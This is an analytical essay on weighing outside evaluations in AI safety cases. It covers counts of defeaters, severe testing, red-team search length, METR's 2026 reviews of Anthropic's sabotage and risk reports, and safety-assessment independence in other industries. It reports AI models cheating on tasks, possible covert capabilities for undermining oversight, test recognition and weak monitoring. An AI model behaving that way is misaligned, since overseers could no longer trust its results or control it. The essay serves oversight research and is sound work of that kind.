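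If an analyst has identified n doubts about a claim and removed i of them, confidence in the claim is i|n, read as "i out of n". This is not a probability, so a claim with a confidence of 0|4 may well be true even though nobody has yet removed any of the four doubts.

Goodenough and colleagues apply the method to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. There are two pieces of evidence: experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguity, and the device's logs show no mistakes by users. Six doubts remain after closer thought:

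- The experts may have reviewed an old design.
- Their review may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials.
- The users may have been unusual.
- The conditions of use may have been unusual.

In the example, the analyst removes the first four of six doubts, which gives a confidence of 4|6. The analyst can remove the doubt about the experts' review because the experts followed accepted practice for such reviews. Without that information, their failure to find a problem would not have been good evidence that there was none. An outside evaluator's clean report also needs to be supported by information about how the evaluation was done.

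The method also helps judge how much a second outside result adds. Suppose the developer in the invented case lists four doubts: the score may be wrong, better prompts might raise it, the puzzles may be a poor stand-in for X, and customers may have better tools. An outside body that repeats the test and gets the same score removes the first doubt, so confidence is 1|4. It stays at 1|4 if two more bodies repeat the test with the same result. A body that writes its own prompts and still can't raise the score much would bring it to 2|4. If an evaluator then raised a fifth doubt, such as whether the model recognised the test, confidence would fall to 2|5, although nobody has learned anything new about the model's ability.

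This arrangement helps keep the developer responsible for its case. The developer must itself state the doubt and explain why the outsider's work removes it. It can't put a passing result from an outside evaluation directly under the top claim and leave the reader to work out the connection.

Goodenough and colleagues think their counts of removed doubts are more informative than probabilities, but in their own example the two methods disagree much less than the percentages suggest. A program has four blocks of code, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error so bad that the block always fails. One successful test runs three of the blocks. The count of removed doubts goes from 0|4 to 3|4, while the probability that the program has no such error rises only from 99.6% to 99.9%. However, the odds rise from about 249:1 to 999:1. The test has a likelihood ratio of about 4 and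 cuts the remaining doubt by three-quarters, just as the count suggests.

Counting has its own problems. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, points out that Cohen used i|n as a ranking. Cohen's tests ran in order of importance, and each included all the tests before it, so passing more of them always meant that a hypothesis had withstood more. Goodenough and colleagues dropped both conditions and added up the doubts as if they were equally serious. Graydon recommends renaming their measure and warning users that its validity still needs careful study.

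The count also depends on how the analyst divides up the argument. The test of the four-block program removes three doubts out of four if the analyst counts blocks, but one out of two if the analyst counts routes through the program. One doubt remains either way, so Goodenough and colleagues advise looking at the remaining doubts and paying little attention to the total. Otherwise, a developer could improve its score from 1|4 to 11|14 by adding ten trivial doubts and answering them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and proposes recording why each one was included and how much it could harm the argument.

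Nobody can know that a list of doubts is complete. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) give the example of an electrician who argues that a newly installed light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. Somebody objects that each could be fine now and fail next week. Outsiders are valuable partly because they may think of such an objection when the developer hasn't.

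### How hard the outsiders tried

A test can remove a doubt only if it could have confirmed that doubt. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo builds her account of evidence on this condition. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data don't support a claim they agree with if the method would almost certainly have produced that agreement even if the claim were false. She calls this "bad evidence, no test".

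One of her examples is a set of clinical trials at Duke University that enrolled more than 100 cancer patients between 2007 and 2010. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would suit each patient. According to a student who raised concerns, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best, so their check was almost bound to succeed. When Baggerly and Coombes at another cancer centre kept the test data properly separate, the predictions were no better than chance. Potti dismissed their result because they had not used his method, but his method was unlikely to expose the model's faults.

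Mayo's severity requirement is that the data agree with the claim and that there be a high probability that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. Mayo (2004) applies this to errors, saying that a test is a good indication that an error is absent if it would very probably have detected the error and did not. Likewise, surviving an outside attack supports the claim that a model cannot do X only if the attackers not only tried sincerely but also had a good chance of succeeding if the model could do X.

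That chance depends heavily on how long the search lasts. Suppose some combination of prompts and tools would let this model do X, and an outside team has a 3% chance of finding it each working day. Suppose also that the developer checks every reported success, so there are no false alarms.

| Length of the search | Chance of finding the combination, if there is one | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Confidence, starting from 80% |
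|---|---|---|---|
| 2 working days | 6% | 1.06 | 81% |
| 2 months (40 working days) | 70% | 3.4 | 93% |
| 6 months (120 working days) | 97% | 39 | 99% |

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot do X, and two outside teams try to get the model to do it, one for two days and the other for two months. If either team succeeds, the claim is false. If both fail, the two-month search provides real support for the claim but the two-day search provides hardly any, so in practice the shorter search can do little more than defeat the claim. "We attacked the model and found nothing" could describe either search, so the report has to include the length of the search and, ideally, some evidence of how often the team succeeds when a model can do X. The team could provide this evidence by attacking a few models that are known to be able to do X.

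A constant 3% a day is optimistic for long searches, because some weaknesses may be of a kind the team would never think of. If a fifth of dangerous models have only weaknesses of this kind, the two-month search brings confidence to 90% and the six-month search to 95%. As with a shared cause of error, the likelihood ratio could then never exceed 5, so bringing in people with different methods would eventually be better than searching longer.

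A claim can also be highly probable without having passed a severe test. A developer may be 99% sure that a very small model can't do a task because much larger models can't. A two-day outside attack that finds nothing doesn't change that confidence. The developer is justified in being 99% sure, but it shouldn't cite the attack as a reason.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, would object to some uses of likelihood ratios. They compare how well two hypotheses fit the observed data, so she thinks they can hide how the data came about. A researcher who stops when the results look good, or picks the best of many analyses, may get the same ratio as one who followed a fixed plan. She also warns against comparing a hypothesis with only one convenient rival. A white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the ratio infinitely favours the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. But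 one white swan is barely a test of the 90% hypothesis, since the true figure could be 30%.

Evaluators of AI models could make the same mistake. Suppose a model refuses every direct request for help with X. The transcripts fit "the model can't do X" far better than "the model does X whenever somebody asks", but they are poor evidence against "the model does X with the right prompts". The ratios in the base example avoid this problem because they compare the claim with its negation, which covers every way the claim could be false. They also use the pass and fail rates of the whole test procedure, including any softening or selection of reports. Mayo's criticism applies to anyone who calculates a ratio from the transcripts without considering how the evaluator obtained and chose them.

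### What to do with a defeater

When an outsider raises a defeater, the developer should attach it to the exact claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument that it attacks. Bloomfield and colleagues allow the doubt to start as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here", provided somebody later investigates it and either dismisses it or turns it into a specific objection.

Until the developer resolves the defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, including the top-level claim. In their 2025 study of the cyber misuse case, Barrett and colleagues explain that any probabilities attached to these claims lose their meaning during that time. A case with an open defeater could still be right, but it is unfinished, and nobody should use it to justify a deployment.

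There are three ways to resolve a defeater.

| Outcome | What the developer does | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and repair | Changes the model, the product or the claim | With its own prompts and a code-execution tool, an outside body raises the score from 5 to 14. The developer removes the tool from the product and arranges new tests without it. |
| Answer with evidence | Shows that the objection is false | A reviewer suspects that the test software crashed during half of the puzzles. The logs and a fresh run show that it didn't. |
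| Record as a residual doubt | Accepts the risk knowingly and gives a reason | An expert expects attackers to have better tools within a year. The developer can't test this now, but explains why a score of 5 leaves enough margin and names the score at which it would reopen the question. |

When a finding defeats a claim, revising the claim is sometimes enough. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that occasionally fails in the cold. Its maker can fix the fault, or it can claim only that the system works reliably above freezing and tell customers not to use it at lower temperatures. An AI developer can narrow its claim in the same way, but it then has to restrict the product to match. For example, a claim that covers a model only without tools is no use to customers who have the model with tools.

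A developer's answer to an objection has to contain something new. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against a chain in which a critic denies a claim and the developer denies the denial, which only restates the claim. A good answer disputes a particular part of the objection, such as the reviewer's assumption that the software had crashed. *Defeater Cards* calls a written reason especially important when a developer dismisses an objection, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. It also recommends recording the assumptions behind the decision, because the objection might become valid again if circumstances change. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep even resolved defeaters in the case as commentary, since later readers may well have the same doubt.

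A developer that accepts a residual doubt needs a reason to think the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and severity. Simply stating that it accepts the risk is not enough. Without the option of accepting such doubts, anybody could block a deployment indefinitely with a minor objection that no evidence could answer. But a developer could also abuse the option to dismiss a serious finding that would be expensive to fix.

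A repaired model needs another outside test, but the developer now knows how the first one worked. If it trained the model to resist the particular prompts that succeeded, those prompts will fail next time even if slightly different ones would still work, so repeating them would be a much less severe test. The developer could also keep making small changes and retesting until the model passed. If the changes made no real difference, this would be no better than commissioning several reports and showing only the most favourable. The outside body should therefore choose new prompts that the developer hasn't seen, and report every earlier attempt along with the final result.

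## When outside and internal findings disagree

When a developer's own tests indicate that its model is safe enough and an outside report concludes the opposite, the developer can often find out why, and doing so is better than settling on a confidence level in between. In the base example, confidence is 93% after a pass on the developer's test alone and 22% after a fail on the outside test alone. The average is 57%, and Bayes' rule gives 47.5% if the two tests err independently. If the outside fail was a false alarm, both of these combined figures are too low, because only the pass counts and confidence should return to 93%. If the model really did what the outside evaluators reported, both are far too high, because the claim that the model is safe enough is almost certainly false.

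Averaging scores can be even worse, because a score is only a lower bound on ability. Suppose the developer claims that its model can't solve 12 of the 40 puzzles, the danger line, and the model solves 5 in the developer's own test and 14 in an outside one. If the 14 is valid, the claim is false, however many other teams get a 5. Yet the average is 9.5, which is below the line and would wrongly appear to support the claim. Averaging makes sense when two teams ran the same test in the same way and only chance separates their scores, as it might with 5 and 7.

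### Sorting the disagreement

The right response depends on what the two sides disagree about.

| Subject of the disagreement | Example from the invented case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The developer reports a score of 5 and the outside body reports 14. | Compare the records, then rerun the test under a protocol that both sides accept. |
| What a fact implies | Both accept the 5, but the outside body thinks the puzzles are a poor stand-in for X. | Find a test for which the two readings predict different results. |
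| Where a threshold lies | Both accept a score of 11. The developer puts the danger line at 12 and the outside body puts it at 10. | Have each side justify its line, and fix one before the next test. |
| Whether the argument supports a conclusion that both accept | Both think the model can't do X, but the outside body thinks the developer hasn't shown it. | Repair the argument, and don't cite the agreement as approval of it. |

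More data rarely settles a dispute about what a fact implies, because each side interprets the new data the same way it interpreted the old. In the invented case, both sides could agree to give the puzzles to people who are known to be able to do X. The developer's position implies that nearly all of them will solve at least 12. If several solve only 5, the outside body was right about the puzzles.

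The last row is the easiest to overlook because the two sides seem to agree. METR's rating system makes such cases visible. In its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR gave the main claims separate ratings for the information provided, the rigour of the analysis, and its own agreement. It could therefore agree with a claim and still find significant faults in the argument for it. METR reserved the label "critical" for faults that made it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion, and it didn't use that label in its March or May reviews.

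### March 2026: the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR received the unredacted report on 11 February, along with a draft critique by an internal team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also had its own measurements of the model's abilities. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, then reviewed the revised report that Anthropic produced on 3 March.

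Anthropic's case had four general claims, and METR's view of one of them changed.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the first version | METR on the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in the model. | Agree | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. | Uncertain | Uncertain |
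| 4. Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult, given Anthropic's safeguards. | Agree | Agree |

Claims 2 and 3 show how two parties can agree on a fact but disagree about what it implies. Nobody disputed that the assessment had found nothing. That finding is reassuring only if claim 3 holds, and METR thought the evidence for claim 3 was weak. The model had shown milder faults that the assessment missed, so it might have worse ones. In its own time-horizon tests, for instance, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it used different software and checks for the two. Three of the eight routes to harm in Anthropic's report relied on the assessment, and METR marked down the analysis of all three.

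The disputes about facts were much easier to resolve. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the information about this scan significantly lacking. Anthropic then told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and that staff had checked these by hand and thought they looked no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded the issue to minor. Another question was whether the model reasoned openly about cheating when testers gave it impossible tasks. Anthropic said it generally did, and METR dropped the point. In both cases METR had to take Anthropic's answer on trust.

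Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Claim 1 dealt mainly with misalignment from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and neglected earlier stages. METR said the revised version still had the two main weaknesses. It doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, and it thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own.

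METR published both reviews and recommends reading the review of the original version. Publishing both is good practice for any developer that revises its case after an outside review. Someone who sees only the final version may overestimate the developer's first attempt, and will learn little about how many mistakes the developer makes without outside review.

### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

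Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

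Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so, but three had initially called it likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

The miscount was a factual dispute with a simple remedy. METR proposed that Anthropic report fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to make this correction, so it left the point out of a second version of its review.

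The argument still failed after the correction. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would all have ticked that box whether they each put the chance at 30% or at 1%, so a unanimous result is no evidence for one estimate over the other. Surveying 1,600 people with the same form wouldn't change that.

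The follow-up could also have biased the result. If some employees misread the question and overstated the model's capabilities while others misread it and understated them, contacting only those with alarming answers would correct only the overstatements. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also objected that employees could see from the survey's title and introduction what Anthropic would use it to rule out.

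A more basic disagreement, which a better survey would not have resolved, was over whether "the risk is low" follows from "the model can't fully automate research". METR rated itself uncertain about this. Research might speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Even if METR's evidence is added to the safety case, the months of public use can't justify the decision to release the model, because they came after it. The next model will also have no such record when it is released.

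METR had already criticised the survey in March, when Anthropic used it in the sabotage report. If a developer records an objection only against the claim under review, it may miss that the same weak evidence supports another claim. It should also record the objection against the evidence and check every claim that depends on that evidence.

A lack of outside objections to part of a safety case is informative only if outside evaluators reviewed that part. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers Anthropic's later disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic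 had not noticed the gap earlier, and it later raised its rating of one of the weapons risks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader in spring 2026 could have found no outside objections to those sections, but this would not have been evidence that the filters were working.

### October 2026: the same verdict for different reasons

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating covered its models as of 15 July, including an internal one it didn't plan to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that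 Anthropic would probably stop several kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, relied only on the internal version of this report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

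METR's agreement that the risk is low may support the claim about covert capabilities, which is at least about ability, but it doesn't support the claims about alignment or safeguards. A reviewer who thinks a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe will call the risk low whether or not the model is misaligned, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the claim that the model is well aligned. Anthropic could truthfully write that "METR agrees that the risk is low", but this would mislead anyone who took it as support for the whole safety case.

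METR's criticism undercuts the inference from Anthropic's evidence, but it also doesn't show that the models are misaligned. A reader who accepts the criticism should therefore go back to roughly the confidence they had before seeing that evidence.

This example uses invented figures to show what happens to such an agreement as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model is misaligned, that it is capable enough to cause the catastrophe, and that the safeguards fail. Its probability is then the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. Suppose also that both sides call any probability below 1% "low".

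| | Developer | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| It has enough ability | 1% | 1% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of a catastrophe | 0.004% | 0.12% |
| The same, if the chance of enough ability rises to 50% | 0.2% | 6% |

Suppose a developer and an outside reviewer both call the risk from a model low, although the reviewer's estimate is 30 times the developer's. The next model is more capable, and both agree about how much. The developer still calls the risk low, but the reviewer now considers it unacceptable. Neither has changed its mind about alignment or safeguards. They disagreed about both from the start, but the first model was too weak for the disagreement to matter.

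The reviewer can work out in advance when it would stop agreeing. With these figures, its estimate crosses 1% once the chance that the model is capable enough exceeds about 8%. Real reviewers can't be this precise, but they can name a test score or a kind of task that would make them stop agreeing, and the developer can put that condition in the safety case.

That point may come quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks, mostly software-related, that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 between 15 July and the publication of METR's review on 20 October. They also find that such abilities are getting harder to measure. A developer that relies on its models' weakness therefore faces both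 stronger models and less certainty about how strong they are.

An accurate entry in Anthropic's safety case might read:

> METR reviewed our internal report without doing any new testing. It agrees that the risk from our models as of 15 July was low, mainly because of their limited abilities. It does not think our evidence rules out misalignment. We do not cite its agreement to support our claims about alignment, monitoring or any later model.

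METR made small changes to its review after comments from Anthropic. But the report itself had been public since August, so any corrections to it would have to appear in an updated version or a later report.

### November 2026: near a threshold

In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which was roughly AI doubling the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not believe it had reached that point.

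METR had far more information for this review than in October because it wrote the review while investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It could therefore challenge a number, whereas the October reviewers had only the report and could mostly challenge its reasoning. The question still wasn't settled, since METR found that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

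The two sides were closer than "crossed" and "not crossed" suggest. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that AI makes its progress 1.9 times as fast, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 1.4 and 2.6. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 42% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. The developer can honestly write that its best estimate is below the threshold, and an outsider with the same estimate can honestly write that the developer has plausibly crossed it.

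More measurement might narrow the range, but the dispute is partly about what the threshold is for. If it is meant as an early warning, a developer that waits until the best estimate passes 2 has about an even chance of getting the warning late. A developer can prevent such disputes by writing the rule as a probability, for example "we act once there is a 20% chance that the figure exceeds 2". Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since the February report. A threshold may need to change, but whoever changes it should show what the old one would have required, so that readers can tell whether a different result comes from an improvement in the model or from the new threshold.

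### What the safety case's author should do

Suppose the outside body in the invented example reports 14 solved puzzles, while the developer's own count is still 5. The person writing the developer's safety case could handle the outside finding in four steps.

1. **Record it against the claim it hits.** The 14 contradicts the sub-claim that the model solves fewer than 12 puzzles even when testers try hard. The author enters the finding there in the outside body's own words, with the model version and date, and notes which kind of disagreement it is. Like any open defeater, it leaves that sub-claim and the top claim unsupported for now.
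2. **Rerun the disputed test under an agreed protocol.** Both teams agree on the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and grader. They also write down beforehand what each possible result would mean, and commit to publishing whatever they find.
3. **Narrow the claim or lower the confidence.** Narrowing works if the rerun reveals a clear boundary, such as a tool that makes the difference. If there is no such boundary, the author has to accept a lower confidence.
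4. **Publish the reason if the developer overrules the finding.** The author names who decided and on what evidence, and the outside body can publish a reply.

For the rerun, it is best to vary the differences between the two tests separately. Say the outside body used its own prompts and gave the model a code-execution tool. The teams could then run all four combinations, perhaps with these results:

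| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompts | 5 | 8 |
| Outside body's prompts | 7 | 14 |

The full table shows that the better prompts are dangerous mainly in combination with the tool. Repeating the two original tests would have confirmed the scores of 5 and 14 but not shown this. The developer can remove the tool from the product and claim only that the model cannot do X without it. The best score without the tool is 7. If that rose by another 59%, the largest gain in the AI Security Institute's cyber test, it would reach about 11, so the narrower claim has only a small margin.

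Some disputes will still be open when a decision is due. Suppose the developer's reading of the evidence gives 93% confidence, the outside body's gives 50%, and the decision-maker thinks each is equally likely to be right. Confidence is then about 72%. This figure averages the confidence levels from two explanations that somebody has examined, and the safety case can show the weights and the reasons for them. A reader who trusts the outside body more can then change the weights, which isn't possible if the author reports only a single blended figure.

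When a developer overrules an outsider, its published reasoning has to address the objection, not just list it under "limitations". In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believed. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for conceding objections without changing its conclusions. A conclusion can still hold despite an objection, but the developer should explain why. For example, it could calculate how high the risk would be if the objection were correct and show that this risk would still be acceptable.

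### Who should decide

Anthropic made the decisions in the METR cases. METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the company had released the model, so they couldn't have affected that release. Anthropic also held the only formal veto, which allowed it to block publication of the reviews in March, May and October. It never used this veto, but METR had no power to block the model's release.

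Neither the person who wrote a safety case nor the outsider who objected to it is a good judge of the objection, so someone else should settle disputes the two can't resolve. Inside a company, this could be a senior manager who didn't write the case, or a board with its own advisers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A body like this has more distance from the product than management does, though it may lack the technical staff to judge a dispute about evaluation awareness. For a threshold that protects the public, a regulator has a better claim to decide than either the developer or an evaluator, because developers and evaluators don't answer to the people at risk.

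If an outside evaluator could veto a release, the developer could not ignore its findings, but every false alarm would block a safe model. Suppose a fail from any evaluator blocks a release in the base example, where 80 of the 100 models are safe and 20 are dangerous.

| Who can block a release | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released, if errors are independent | Dangerous models released, with a 20% shared cause |
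|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Any of three evaluators | 11.4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Giving one evaluator a veto stops 14 dangerous models but also blocks 4 safe ones, which is worthwhile if the harm is severe. Vetoes for two more evaluators block another 7.4 safe models. They stop 5.5 more dangerous ones if the evaluators' errors are independent, but only 2 more if a shared cause can mislead them all. Giving every evaluator a veto is therefore hard to justify without evidence that they catch different faults.

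The table leaves out how a veto would change behaviour. People would blame an evaluator with a veto for any disaster it allowed but would seldom notice a safe model it had blocked, so it would have a reason to exaggerate the risks. A developer would have more to lose from an unfavourable finding, which would give it more reason to choose a lenient evaluator and show it less. A veto would also give the evaluator's private judgement great power in a field that, as Cotra points out, has no settled methods. A veto is easier to defend when it rests on a specific result, such as a successful rerun of a dangerous task, than when it rests on a general view that the developer's argument is weak.

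A temporary veto would avoid some of these problems. Certain specified kinds of outside finding would pause the release until the developer had answered in writing and someone who didn't write the answer had ruled on it. A time limit would prevent an evaluator who is never satisfied from blocking the release indefinitely. The limit would have to be long enough to rerun the evaluation properly, or the developer could just wait for it to expire.

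An outside evaluator could also have the final say over how the developer describes the evaluator's work. The developer couldn't cite the evaluator's agreement for any claim the evaluator had not endorsed. If the evaluator raised a false alarm, the developer would lose an endorsement but could still release the model. After October, for instance, Anthropic could have quoted METR on the July models' limited abilities but not on the strength of its monitoring. This wouldn't stop a reckless developer from releasing a model. That would take someone with legal power over the release.

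## How much outside evidence a decision needs

Whoever can stop a release also has to decide how much outside evidence to require before allowing it. Older safety-critical industries decide this in advance. They require more independence where a failure would do more harm, and they specify whether the outsider's work serves as evidence that the system is safe, a check on someone else's argument, or a condition of approval. These roles can overlap, but a signature that serves only as a condition of approval can satisfy a regulator without making it any more likely that the system is safe.

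### The independence scale in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and computerised safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Clause 8 requires a "functional safety assessment", in which one or more people judge how much safety the system achieves before anyone depends on it. How separate these assessors must be from the project depends on the harm a failure could do. A 1997 text of the standard, IEC (1997), gives these minimum levels:

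| Typical consequence of a failure | Who should assess the system |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or an independent department |
| Several deaths | An independent department or an independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

A second table in the clause applies the same steps to the four safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be. The 2010 edition keeps the same three kinds of assessor, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*.

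Where the table offers a choice, the more independent assessor is appropriate if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the developer has little experience with similar designs. A frontier AI model is complex and in many ways new, so it would usually need the more independent assessor.

The scale is flexible in that a developer can use a less independent assessor if it writes down why. An "independent organisation" can also belong to the same company if its management and resources are separate from the main development team's. A safety division inside an AI company might qualify. It could catch mistakes the model's builders missed, but its staff would still gain from the company's success. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) takes a stricter view, that the higher levels increasingly call for assessors outside the development organisation, though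 Intertek sells such assessments.

The clause requires more access than most AI evaluators get. Assessors must have access to everyone who worked on any stage of the system and to all relevant information and equipment. At the end, they recommend accepting the system, accepting it with qualifications, or rejecting it.

Assessors mainly check the developer's work and reasoning. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes them spot-checking the main documents and questioning staff. One or two people typically need a few days to prepare and another day or two on site. In the process industry, which uses the related standard IEC 61511, an assessment is also a condition of starting up. Lundteigen adds that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions, so its scale does not already cover frontier AI, though AI regulators could copy it.

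### Two legs in nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats independent work as evidence in its own right. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for ONR inspectors, divides the safety case for safety software into two parts. The first, "production excellence", is evidence that the supplier followed good design standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The second is "independent confidence building", in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software and the supplier's development process and tests. Wherever practicable, this team should use different methods from the supplier's.

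ONR may expect less of one leg when the other is stronger, but both have to be sound. A careful supplier still needs outside tests, and even excellent tests can't make up for careless development. How much the second leg adds depends on the faults the two share, as the earlier calculations showed. For the most important systems, people independent of the checkers must also judge whether the checks were adequate.

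ONR has a useful rule for when the independent team finds a significant number of faults. The supplier can't just correct them, because so many faults cast doubt on the whole production process. The operator has to search that process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. In the invented AI case, suppose an outside body re-marks 10 of the 40 puzzles and finds that the developer scored 3 of them wrongly. Under ONR's rule, the developer would have to correct those 3 scores, find out why its scoring went wrong, and re-mark the other 30 puzzles.

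ONR also limits the reliability an operator can claim for a computer-based system. Without a sufficiently robust justification, such as the two legs provide, the operator should claim no better than about three failures in every ten demands. Even with such a justification, ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim that anyone can currently justify for a single system. Supporting that figure by testing alone takes about 46,000 tests in a row without a failure, which is the number ONR gives for 99% confidence. A system with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row, and for p = 1/10,000 this chance falls to 1% only after about 46,000 tests. The tests must also resemble the demands the system will meet in service. Outside evaluators of AI models seldom run so many tests, and they often can't know how customers will use the model.

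Certificates from outside test houses carry limited weight. According to *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* (Parkes, 2022), published information from an accredited test house may support the case for a low-integrity commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) component. But the operator still has to check that the test house's methods were good enough and that its findings apply to the planned use. An AI company that builds on another developer's model could treat an outside evaluation of that model the same way.

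### Assessors in rail and defence

When a European railway makes a significant change, such as installing a new kind of signalling, EU Regulation 402/2013 requires an independent assessment body to check the company's safety argument, covering both how it managed the risks and the results it obtained. The company needs the body's safety assessment report before it can go ahead, but the verdict doesn't strictly have to be favourable. The company decides how to act on the report, and must justify and document its disagreement with any part of it.

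Whether a change counts as significant depends partly on how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily the company could monitor and reverse it. Reversibility is especially relevant to AI because a developer can withdraw a model it offers on its own servers but can't get back weights it has published. Publishing a model's weights therefore needs more outside evidence than offering the same model on the developer's servers.

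The British Ministry of Defence's project team for an aircraft or other equipment is responsible for appointing an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. The audit checks the argument, but the ministry's own staff still have to understand the case and make the decision. The Royal Air Force lost an aircraft in 2006 after both the adviser and the staff had failed to do their part.

### The Nimrod safety case

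On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

The aircraft did have a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's project team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Independent reported that Haddon-Cave said QinetiQ should have acted as the ministry's "conscience". Its job included checking that BAE had classified the risks properly and given evidence that they were under control.

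According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. It deliberately did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left this way. QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable".

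BAE misled QinetiQ as well as the ministry, which partly excuses QinetiQ. But many of the open hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work, and an adviser who had read the reports could have asked about them.

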